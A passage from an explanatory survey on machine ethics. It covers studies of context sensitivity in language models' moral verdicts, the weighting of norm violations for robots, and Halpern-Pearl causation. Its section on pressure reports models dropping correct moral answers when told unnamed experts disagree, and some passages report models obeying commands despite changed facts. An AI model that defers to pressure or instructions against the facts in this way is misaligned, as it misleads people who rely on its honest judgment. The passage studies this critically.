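Graff accepts that a network might still learn to do the right thing, but argues that we could not be confident that it had, because good results on past cases would not show how it would treat new ones. He also argues that we could not correct it as we correct a person, by explaining what was wrong or asking it to imagine someone else's point of view. This second argument is less convincing for language models, which can change their answers in response to explanations in ordinary language.

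Researchers can partly test his doubt about new cases by changing one feature of a dilemma at a time and seeing whether the verdict changes. MoReBench scores a model's reasoning, but several 2026 studies compare verdicts on pairs of cases, which is closer to what the two demands require.

### Changing facts that may be relevant

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) introduces Contextual MoralChoice, a data set built from an existing collection of difficult dilemmas. Each dilemma offers one action that breaks a common moral rule and one that does not. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, generated up to three variations of each dilemma, all meant to make breaking the rule more attractive, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The final set has 302 base dilemmas, with 269 variations that stress consequences, 138 that add emotional detail and 178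 that make the person affected someone close.

In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The table shows how each variation changes this story. It also gives the average rise across the dilemmas, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action.

| Variation | Change to the hostage story | People | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-8B |
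|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes | 8.3 | 5.3 | 17.5 |
| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas | 10.5 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 12.2 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

The researchers tested 22 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and GPT. They gave each model each dilemma 60 times, with three forms of question and the two actions in both orders, so that a preference for "option A" would not distort the result. In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them became more likely to break it when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models that kept to the rules most firmly in the base dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

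For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of any dilemma. Their judgments shifted most when relationships or emotions were changed, while most models' judgments shifted most when consequences were changed. The ranking of the human results is uncertain because their error ranges overlap widely. The participants were mostly young Europeans and were told to follow their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over consequences.

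Agreement with people on the base dilemmas did not guarantee agreement about context. Conversely, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the human answer in only 35 per cent of the base dilemmas, but it was among the models that best matched people on which dilemmas were most affected by added consequences and emotion.

Whether these shifts are faults depends on the variation. Further crimes by the gang are a new reason to act, so a model that gives them some weight is responding properly. The screams add little, since anyone would expect hostages to be terrified, so a shift there looks more like a fault. The family version is disputed because many people think we owe more to our relatives than to strangers, while an impartial consequentialist would count every hostage equally. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much sensitivity is desirable. They also tested no morally irrelevant additions, so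 some of the shift may be a reaction to any extra text.

A model can also err by keeping the same verdict when the context changes. Some of the dilemmas contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger. In these cases, the added context changed people's judgments a great deal but hardly affected the models' verdicts. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions is the cause. The finding comes from a small number of dilemmas, but a machine that gives a command too much weight will miss cases where the facts have made it wrong to obey.

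### Changing facts that should not matter

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant context changes a model's moral verdicts. They collected 60 "distractors", half short texts and half pictures, split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. An unpleasant text might describe a foul smell, and a pleasant one a picnic. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because those could excuse someone from a duty. They then showed the model a distractor followed by an unrelated moral question. Some of the questions came from the Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi.

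The largest effect was on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. In cases with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered its probability of choosing the rule-following action by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral texts also lowered it, so much of the drop seems to come from adding any text. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by up to about 10 points across the models. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, became over 20 points more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong after an unpleasant text, and over 15 points more likely than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, often showed no significant effect, and pictures had small effects.

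These changes are faults, because an earlier bad smell has no bearing on whether to help an injured person. One possible cause appears in Qwen3-4B's written reasoning, which included the idea that the smell might have put the user in a bad mood and affected his decision. That would help predict what he will do, but not decide what he should do. Shaw and colleagues point to experiments in which smells and noise affected how helpful people were, but this is a human weakness that models shouldn't aim to match.

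Small edits to the dilemma itself may matter less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. They used one language model to rewrite the posts and four others to judge them: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict. The four models made 129,156 judgements of rewritten posts, and the researchers compared each one with the same model's usual verdict on the original post.

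Surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. Most of these changes were probably random variation, because the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they judged the same text again. Changing the point of view, by retelling the story in a neutral first-person voice or in the third person without the forum's own jargon, altered 24.3 per cent. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts of all kinds and found that every one preserved the central conflict.

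Many of these changes look like faults, because a person who wants fair advice should not get a different answer for calling himself "the main person" instead of "I". They are partly excusable, since a listener may reasonably be suspicious of someone describing his own quarrel, and the third-person version hides that the narrator has a stake in it. But the facts in both versions come from the same one-sided account, and if the model had that information, there would be no reason for its answers to differ.

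Another set of edits added a sentence designed to shift the blame. When a narrator admitted that he had reacted the same way before, the models tended to blame him more, which is reasonable because a pattern of behaviour is relevant to blame. They also blamed him more when he reported that most people thought he had overreacted, which is weaker evidence. Sentences in which he defended himself were meant to reduce the blame but often increased it.

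The way the researchers asked for a verdict had an even larger effect. They varied whether the model gave its explanation before its verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. Verdicts under the structured prompts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time, and 35.7 per cent of the results were the same under all three arrangements. These changes are faults, because the order of verdict and explanation has nothing to do with the quarrel, but the figures probably overstate how common they are. The sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the "no one at fault" cases in which models are least stable. Another model also sorted the free-form answers into categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

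### Pressure without reasons

If Pepper refuses, Alice might say that everyone in the office thinks it is fine to take the backpack. Her claim adds no information about what Bob wants. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied this kind of pressure by telling nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving their reasons. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The study collected 972,000 responses to factual and moral questions with two possible answers. The pressure sometimes favoured the answer that the benchmark marked as correct and sometimes the other one.

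The researchers summarised each model with a ratio:

A = (share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure) / (share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure)

A model with a ratio well above 1 follows good advice more readily than bad. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right ones, and the average of their individual ratios was 1.58. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent, and the average ratio was 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish good advice from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

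This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Before any pressure, the models answered only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions correctly, which is no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, pressure toward the right answer and pressure toward the wrong one should change its answers about equally often, giving a ratio near 1. The researchers repeated the analysis on high-confidence answers and on questions where most models agreed, but neither check selects questions that the models could answer correctly. The factual result also varies between models. GPT-4o had a ratio of 3.26, but both Qwen models were below 1.

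The rates of change are more informative than the ratio. Under strong misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2 per cent of its correct moral answers, compared with 13.1 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Giving up a correct answer because unnamed experts disagree is a fault. A model that corrects a wrong answer for the same reason reaches a better verdict, but its reasoning is no better, and it might also have followed the experts from a right answer to a wrong one.

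### Making verdicts more selective

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so current models may have different error rates. The attempted remedies are still instructive because most of them changed how much the models reacted to context rather than which parts they reacted to. Kim and Flanigan found that asking models to reason before answering made them follow both helpful and misleading pressure more often, while telling them to judge independently made them follow both less often, by similar amounts.

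Sauter and Schirmer tried to change how one model, Llama-3.1-8B, responds to context by altering its internal activity. They recorded this activity on dilemmas with and without the added context and averaged the difference to get a direction associated with that kind of context. Subtracting this direction while the model was running could remove the shift towards rule-breaking, and adding it made the shift larger. The intervention lowered scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. A model altered to give less weight to family ties will presumably also do so when they matter, for example when a parent has a duty to look after a child.

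Reasoning reduced the effect of the irrelevant smells and picnics in the clear cases but did not remove it. An instruction to ignore irrelevant context worked inconsistently and made two of the models worse. Shaw and colleagues suggest separating the collection of facts from the decision, so that the model bases its verdict on a short statement of the case. Pepper could first record the facts about ownership, consent and Alice's purpose, and leave out the sound of her voice. This would keep Alice's mood from affecting the verdict, provided that whatever writes the summary can tell whether she is upset about Bob's laptop or unable to breathe.

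## Measuring the strength of a violation

Violation strength is how serious a breach of a norm is, regardless of who is to blame for it. Pepper can refuse to help Alice break into a laptop without working out exactly how bad the break-in would be, but when every option breaks a norm, it has to compare the breaches. For example, if Alice is having an asthma attack and the inhaler is in Bob's backpack, which he has told everyone to leave alone, Pepper must either go against Bob's wishes or leave Alice without the inhaler.

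### Bindingness, departure and blame

Suppose a hospital limits its delivery robots to 6 km/h. The strength of a violation depends on how binding the limit is, which depends on how strongly the hospital insists on it, and on how far the robot exceeds it. A robot exceeds the limit slightly at 7 km/h and greatly at 15. If a faulty sensor misreported the robot's speed, the robot may deserve less blame, but going 15 km/h is still just as serious a violation.

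Formal logics of obligation usually treat an action as required, permitted or forbidden, but people recognise degrees. Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, had 190 people rank and rate expressions that someone might use to teach a community's norms. On a scale from 1 to 11, "frowned upon" scored 4.25, "objectionable" 5.89, "unacceptable" 7.31, "barred" 9.47 and "forbidden" 10.58. Expressions for prescribing an action ranged from "suggested" at 5.36 to "required" at 10.30. These ratings measure only how binding each expression makes a norm, because participants did not judge particular violations.

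*PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated societies of agents, also scores how binding a rule is separately. A language model estimates, from 1 to 100, how strongly an agent believes that, in the current context, others expect it to follow a rule such as stopping at a red light. The model scores the benefit of breaking the rule separately, and a further step assesses whether breaking it would be legitimate.

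Engineers of self-driving cars have done more work on measuring how far behaviour departs from a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) treats each rule as a function that scores how badly a course of events violates it. Each rule can have its own unit, such as metres for leaving a lane or speed squared for hitting a pedestrian. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates scores from 0 to 1 for a single moment, for a whole drive in relation to one other road user, and for all road users together. These scores can distinguish a car that passes one cyclist too closely for a second from one that does so to every cyclist it meets.

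### Giving each norm a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, developed a method for a robot that cannot satisfy all its norms. They tested it on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has four norms, each with a weight that represents its importance:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
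| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The norms are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", F "at some future step", X "at the next step" and U "until". The cleaning norm is G roomsClean, and the damage norm is G ¬robotDamaged, where ¬ means "not".

A planner that only maximised the chance of satisfying every norm would be useless here. The person keeps making messes, so that chance is zero whatever the robot does, and all plans look equally good. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend a norm for a step at a price:

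1. Software converts each norm into an automaton, a simple device that reads what is true at each step and keeps track of whether the robot is satisfying the norm.
2. At each step, the robot chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. The automaton for a suspended norm ignores that step, and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight.
3. The method adds up the costs, giving later ones slightly less importance:

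   Violation cost = Σ γ^t × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

Here t is the number of steps from now, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The planner combines the automata with a Markov decision process, a model of the possible states of the world and the probability that each action leads from one to another. It repeatedly updates its estimate of the lowest expected cost from each state until it has a policy that minimises that cost.

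When the robot's only norm is to keep the rooms clean, it sometimes stops to recharge, because a flat battery would force it to suspend the norm forever. When it finds a puddle that could damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for damage.

The method becomes impractical with many norms, because each extra norm doubles the number of combinations of kept and suspended norms at every step. The planner also needs all the probabilities in advance, and someone has to supply the weights.

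### The broken glass

In another test, there is broken glass on the floor of one room. Vacuuming it will damage the robot, and leaving it will injure the person if they walk in, which has a probability of 0.125 at each step. The robot cannot warn them. Ignoring the glass for one step breaks the cleaning norm and risks breaking the norm against injury:

1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001

Vacuuming costs 200, so the robot vacuums.

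The verdict changes if an injury is unlikely enough. If the probability of injury is p, the two options are equally bad when 1 + 40,000p = 200, or p = 0.004975, so the robot leaves the glass if the risk is below about one in 200. The weights also imply that 200 damaged robots are as bad as one injured person, since 40,000 / 200 = 200.

But the one-step sum makes leaving the glass look better than it is, because the glass will still be there at the next step. If the robot waits one step and then vacuums, the sum is 1 for the dirty floor, 40,000p for the risk and 0.99 × 200 = 198 for the damage, or 199 + 40,000p in total. This is less than 200 only if p is below one in 40,000. The same threshold applies if the robot considers leaving the glass forever and the risk stays constant. A full planner would therefore be much more cautious than one that used the one-step sum.

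The method also ignores how badly the person is hurt. It measures a violation only by how many steps the robot suspends the norm for, so a scratch can count as much as a severed artery. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that can also count the objects involved, so that stealing two items counts twice as much as stealing one.

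### What the arithmetic assumes

Calculations like these assume that violation strengths lie on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Length is an example, since 4 metres is twice as long as 2. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the values, and an interval scale also gives the differences between them.

The puddle example shows that changing the weights can change the robot's choice even if their order stays the same. Suppose the weights for cleaning, interrupting, damage and injury were 100, 150, 200 and 40,000, in the same order as before. Waiting for the puddle to evaporate would then have a violation strength of 297, and the robot would choose the damage, at 200. Changing the weights while preserving the differences between them can also change the choice. Adding 200 to each original weight raises the strength for waiting to 597 but the strength for damage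 to only 400, so the robot would again choose the damage. Some other changes would leave the choice in this example the same, but only multiplying every weight by the same positive number preserves the choice in every case.

People's judgements probably do not provide a ratio scale, and Malle leaves open whether the ratings of norm strength are even an interval scale. Using the ratings directly as weights would have strange results. A one-in-eight risk of breaking a "forbidden" norm would count as 10.58 × 0.125 = 1.32, less than the 4.25 for certainly doing something that people merely frown upon.

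A second assumption is that the strengths of separate violations can be added. This works well for some combinations. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, also add the weights of broken norms, and they point out an advantage of this for norms that take effect only after another norm is broken. If a robot that injures someone must call for help, then injuring a person and failing to call has a greater total weight than the injury alone, whatever positive weights the designer chose.

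Adding weights is less convincing when norms overlap. If a designer adds "protect people's health" to the vacuum cleaner's list with a weight of 40,000, the total for an injury rises to 80,000, although the injury is no worse than before. Small wrongs can also add up to a large one, so interrupting 8,000 phone calls at once would count as much as injuring somebody.

Adding costs over time raises another problem. In the last of Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests, the robot can warn the person about the glass, though this may interrupt a phone call. There is a 0.8 chance that the call will still be going on when the robot arrives. Warning the person and then leaving the glass on the floor forever costs:

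5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96

This is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up. Almost all of the cost comes from the permanently dirty floor. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the total would be 203.98 and the robot would vacuum. The discount factor, a technical setting that seems to have little to do with ethics, therefore determines what the robot does. A factor of 0.99 also makes an injury 69 steps from now count half as much as one today. Kasenberg and Scheutz call such discounting debatable, but they need a way to keep the cost of an endless violation finite. Averaging the cost per step over an infinite future would do this, but temporary violations would then count for nothing.

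Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid probabilities by assuming the worst case that the agent considers possible. In their example, a car should move right for an emergency vehicle, with a weight of 1, but must not move right if a cyclist is there, with a weight of 2. If the car cannot rule out a cyclist, the worst-case violation has a weight of 2 if it moves and 1 if it stays, so it stays. A planner that minimized the expected violation weight would move if the chance of a cyclist were below one half. The worst-case rule needs less information, but it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist like a near certainty.

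### Weights or strict priorities

A designer who doesn't want to trade injuries against robots can rank the norms instead. Under a strict priority (lexicographic) ordering, the machine compares its options on the most important norm first and considers the next norm only to break a tie. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system by Neufeld that learns to predict norm violations and ordinary rewards separately and always puts avoiding violations first, so no reward can justify an additional expected violation.

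Strict priority avoids a serious fault of weights. Suppose a falling shelf will damage 201 robots unless the planner diverts it towards a person, who will be injured. If the damage to the robots has a total weight of 40,200 and the injury has a weight of 40,000, a planner that uses weights diverts the shelf. Most people would find this wrong if the damage to the robots were only a loss of property. Raising the weight of an injury to 4 million would only raise the number of robots needed to 20,001, whereas a strict ordering protects the person however many robots there are.

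A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that it can never select some of the options that involve a genuine trade-off. For example, Pepper might have to keep either of two patients waiting for ten minutes, or both for six. If a minute of waiting has weight a for one patient and b for the other, the weighted total is 10a or 10b when one patient waits and 6a + 6b when both do. The total for both is always more than the smaller of 10a and 10b, so no choice of weights leads Pepper to share the delay. A strict priority between the patients would also rule out sharing it.

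The main problem with strict priority is that it gives tiny risks unlimited importance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) considers a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement. There is a 0.001 chance that one of them will enter the road whatever the car does. Slowing down raises the chance, because some may think the car is letting them cross. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority, followed by staying in lane, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below both.

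| Option | Expected collision score | Other violations |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1.75 | Slight delay to traffic |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | Delay to traffic, discomfort |
| Keep the same speed but move over | 0 | 1 metre out of lane |

If the car compares expected scores and tolerates no risk, it first rejects the two options that could lead to a collision. It then rejects moving over, because that breaks the lane rule, and brakes hard. A car that did this whenever it passed people on a pavement would be almost unusable, and sudden stops have their own dangers.

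Wongpiromsarn addresses this by giving each rule a threshold and ignoring any risk below it. The car continues as before with a collision threshold of 0.225, but moves over when the collision threshold is zero and lane keeping has a tolerance of 1 metre. The thresholds make the ordering practical, but to choose one, the designer has to decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable for the sake of traffic and comfort, which is much the same trade-off as with weights.

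Kasenberg and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving each rule both a weight and a priority level. Weights determine trade-offs within a level but never between levels. Their test robot shops for a user who wants glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. The rule against leaving with unpaid goods has a higher priority than the rule to bring everything the user wants, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch, and it would not steal however many items the user wanted. This seems right for ordinary shopping, but the same robot would also refuse to take an unpaid inhaler for someone struggling to breathe, unless a rule about emergencies had at least as high a priority.

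### The argument from incommensurable values

Both methods assume that a designer can compare breaches of very different norms. Joseph Raz and other philosophers have argued that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. Applied to violation strengths, the argument has five steps:

1. Weights give every breach a number.
2. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.
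3. So weights imply that, of any two breaches, either one is worse or they are exactly as bad as each other.
4. For some pairs, neither is true. Destroying a family's only photographs and injuring their dog may be such a pair.
5. So no set of weights represents these breaches correctly.

A small change to the example supports step 4. If losing the photographs and injuring the dog were equally bad, losing one more photograph would make the first clearly worse. But someone who could not choose between them before probably still could not. The breaches therefore do not seem equally bad, even though neither seems worse.

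One reply is that there is always a correct answer and people are just bad at finding it. Two distant hills have definite heights, even if an observer can't tell which is higher and still couldn't if one were a centimetre taller. Even if this is right, the designer still has no good reason to choose one number over another.

Others reply that people make these comparisons all the time. A government that decides how much to spend on safer roads is trading injuries against money, even if it doesn't say so. However, having to choose does not show that the chosen option was better, since a person with one ticket and two equally deserving friends also has to choose.

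Ruth Chang accepts that some values have no common measure but denies that this makes them incomparable. Destroying one blurred photograph is clearly less bad than killing the dog, although the two losses are of different kinds. She calls two options "on a par" when neither is better and they are not equal. On this view, a machine could still rank many breaches and would lack a ranking only for the close cases.

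The designer of a rulebook can rank one rule above another, rank them equally, or leave them incomparable. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules. Incomparability applies to whole rules, whatever the size of the breach, so if one option scratches a fence and another kills twenty dogs, the rulebook ranks neither above the other. This conflicts with Chang's point that large differences are often easy to judge. The machine still has to do something, so it needs a further rule, such as asking a person, choosing at random or taking the option that is easiest to reverse.

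A designer can keep the weights and check how much the verdict depends on them. In the one-step sum for the broken glass, the robot vacuums if an injury's weight is above 1,592. The designer's figure of 40,000 could be 25 times too high without changing the result, so the designer doesn't need to know exactly how many robots a person is worth. If a small change in the weights reversed the verdict, the machine could treat the case as too close to call. Checking the weights this way is probably the best practical answer to the argument, although the designer still has to decide which range of weights is reasonable.

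### Where the numbers could come from

The obvious way to get weights is to ask people how wrong various actions are, but their ratings may mix the strength of a violation with blame. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) includes ratings from a national online panel on a five-point scale. A professor who gives a student a bad grade just because he dislikes him scored 3.7, and a US ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans scored 2.8. The professor's score reflects his motive. If he had given the same grade by mistake, people would probably have rated it as less wrong, although the student would have been treated just as unfairly. Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, describes moral judgements as evaluations that people make in response to a norm violation, and such evaluations can take in intention and character as well as the violation.

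Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) scores norm violation in speech from 0 to 1. It defines violation as what a particular audience perceives, and makes no claim about objective wrongness.

Language models can produce ratings cheaply, but they are a poor substitute for people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked violations in roughly the same order as people did, but on average rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more serious and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. Models may also miss changes in meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared moral ratings of someone who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves" with ratings of someone who does so before "buying food for their children".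 The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the model's rose from 3.7 to 3.81. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that the ratings of two small models also depended on who the user was, which should have no effect on how serious a violation is.

Comparisons don't require a numerical scale, because people only have to say which of two violations is worse. The answers fit on a single scale only if they are transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is also worse than C. Statistical methods can turn many comparisons into numbers by using how often people disagree, but this measures agreement more directly than strength. If everybody says that injuring a person is worse than damaging a robot, the answers do not show whether it is twice as bad or 10,000 times as bad.

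A researcher could estimate how many times worse one violation is than another by asking about risk, for example what chance of injuring someone would be as bad as certainly damaging a robot. An answer of one in 200 would imply the weights that Kasenberg and Scheutz chose. However, people are often inconsistent about small probabilities, and some will refuse to name any acceptable chance. Their refusal may be evidence that they give strict priority to avoiding injury, or they may just dislike the question.

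In *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, Wen and Williams (2022) need a number for how severe a violation is so that a robot can match the harshness of its reply to it. They suggest that the robot could learn this number from human data or from a single spoken instruction, or calculate it by a utilitarian analysis. The utilitarian calculation measures harm, so it would miss any wrong that harms nobody, such as reading Bob's files if he never finds out or suffers from it.

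Legal penalties are public, detailed and the product of long debate, and they have natural units such as years in prison or amounts of money. Some closely track how far an act departs from the rule, such as speeding fines that rise with the driver's speed. But many also depend on blame. Murder and manslaughter both involve a death, and the sentences differ largely because of what the killer intended. Legislators may also raise a penalty because an offence is hard to detect or has become common. A designer who copied legal penalties to measure the strength of a violation would therefore also copy judgements about guilt and deterrence. The designer would also need another measure for most everyday wrongs, such as interrupting a phone call, because they carry no legal penalty.

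## Whether the machine caused the harm

Many norms forbid causing harm, so a machine that applies them has to decide whether a particular act caused a particular outcome. An actual cause is an event that brought about one outcome on one occasion. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts claims about actual causes, such as "the faulty brakes caused the accident", with general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". If Pepper brings Alice the backpack and she gets into Bob's laptop, the question is whether bringing the backpack was an actual cause of the break-in.

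### The but-for test

Courts often use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. If Alice had no other way to reach the laptop, Pepper's errand counts as a cause under this test. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes two kinds of case in which the test fails.

Sometimes two causes are each enough to produce a harm. Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned without the match or without the lightning, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

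The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have caused the same harm. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example in which Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits with another, ready to throw if she doesn't. Her throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Teams of robots could produce such cases every day. If a second robot takes over any errand that Pepper drops, the but-for test implies that Pepper never causes the harm its errands do.

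### Structural causal models and the Halpern-Pearl definition

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Factors outside the model set the exogenous variables, which represent the background. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value. The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. Recalculating everything that depends on the variable then shows what would have happened if it had taken that value.

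The case of Pepper and the second robot needs three endogenous variables:

- P is 1 if Pepper fetches the backpack and 0 if it does not.
- S is 1 if the second robot fetches it and 0 if it does not.
- L is 1 if Alice gets the backpack and 0 if she does not.

The equations are S = 1 − P and L = max(P, S). Pepper fetches the backpack, so P = 1, S = 0 and L = 1. Setting P to 0 makes S equal to 1, and L is still 1, so the but-for test fails.

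Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of variables and a different value x′ such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
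- AC3: X = x contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Pepper's errand meets AC1, since Pepper fetched the backpack and Alice got it. For AC2, let W contain only S, held at its actual value of 0 because the second robot did not go. If P is then set to 0, L = max(0, 0) = 0, so Alice does not get the backpack. AC3 holds because P = 1 is a single event. AC3 would exclude "Pepper fetched the backpack and played a tune" as a cause, because the tune made no difference. Pepper's errand is therefore an actual cause of Alice getting the backpack, even though the second robot would have fetched it if Pepper had not.

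### Differences between the versions

The earlier versions also allow W to take values it did not actually have, provided X = x would still have been enough for the outcome. The three versions give different results for the forest fire and differ in computational complexity.

| Version | Values allowed for W | Cause of the fire | Complexity of deciding causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any that pass a test of sufficiency | Lightning and match, each separately | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
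| 2005 | Any that pass a stricter test | Lightning and match, each separately | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | Actual values only | Lightning and match together | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP. The D classes combine an NP-like search with a co-NP-like check at the level shown. In the 2015 version, the search is for a suitable W and the check is for superfluous parts in the possible cause. If the possible cause is a single event, such as Pepper's errand, no check is needed and the problem is NP-complete. A program can try every W in a model as small as Pepper's, but not in a large one.

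The 2001 version also has a fault that would affect Pepper's case. Suppose that Pepper delivers the backpack, Alice loses interest, and Carol breaks into the laptop over the network. This has the same structure as an example in which one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man kills a prisoner. Unlike the later versions, the 2001 version counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, so it would also count Pepper's errand as a cause of Carol's break-in.

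The 2015 version also has awkward results. Halpern considers a case where one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms would have been enough to kill them, only the first company is a cause, although the law would typically treat the second as a contributor. If 50 would have been enough, neither company is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Halpern claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the right one. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account.

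### Degrees of responsibility

A definition of cause gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, which depends on how close an act came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

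Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, changing any one of the winner's six votes reverses the result, so k = 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any remaining vote is decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's responsibility is 1/501. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

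These numbers do not add up to a fixed total. The six voters in the close election have a combined responsibility of 6, and the eleven in the landslide have 11/6. A designer could also lower each robot's figure by adding unneeded robots, without reducing the harm.

The result can also depend on which contingencies are allowed. In another version of the rock story, both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her responsibility is 1 if the calculation may hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. But Billy's aim was perfect, so Chockler and Halpern consider treating that contingency as unreasonable and excluding it. The calculation must then suppose that Billy did not throw, which is one change, so Suzy's responsibility falls to 1/2. They also say that their measure is not a full account of moral responsibility, because it ignores the agent's intentions and alternatives.

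### Why the theory needs a notion of what is normal

Some cases have the same equations but seem to differ in what caused the outcome. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) discuss an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The assassin's restraint and the antidote are each enough for survival, just as the lightning and the match are each enough for the fire. Yet most people would call the match a cause of the fire, while few would call the antidote a cause of the survival.

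Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what moral norms, laws or policies require. An imagined situation can be used in AC2 only if it is at least as normal as the real one. The ranking also makes some causes better than others. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but a room without a lit match is far more normal than one without oxygen, so people name the match as the cause.

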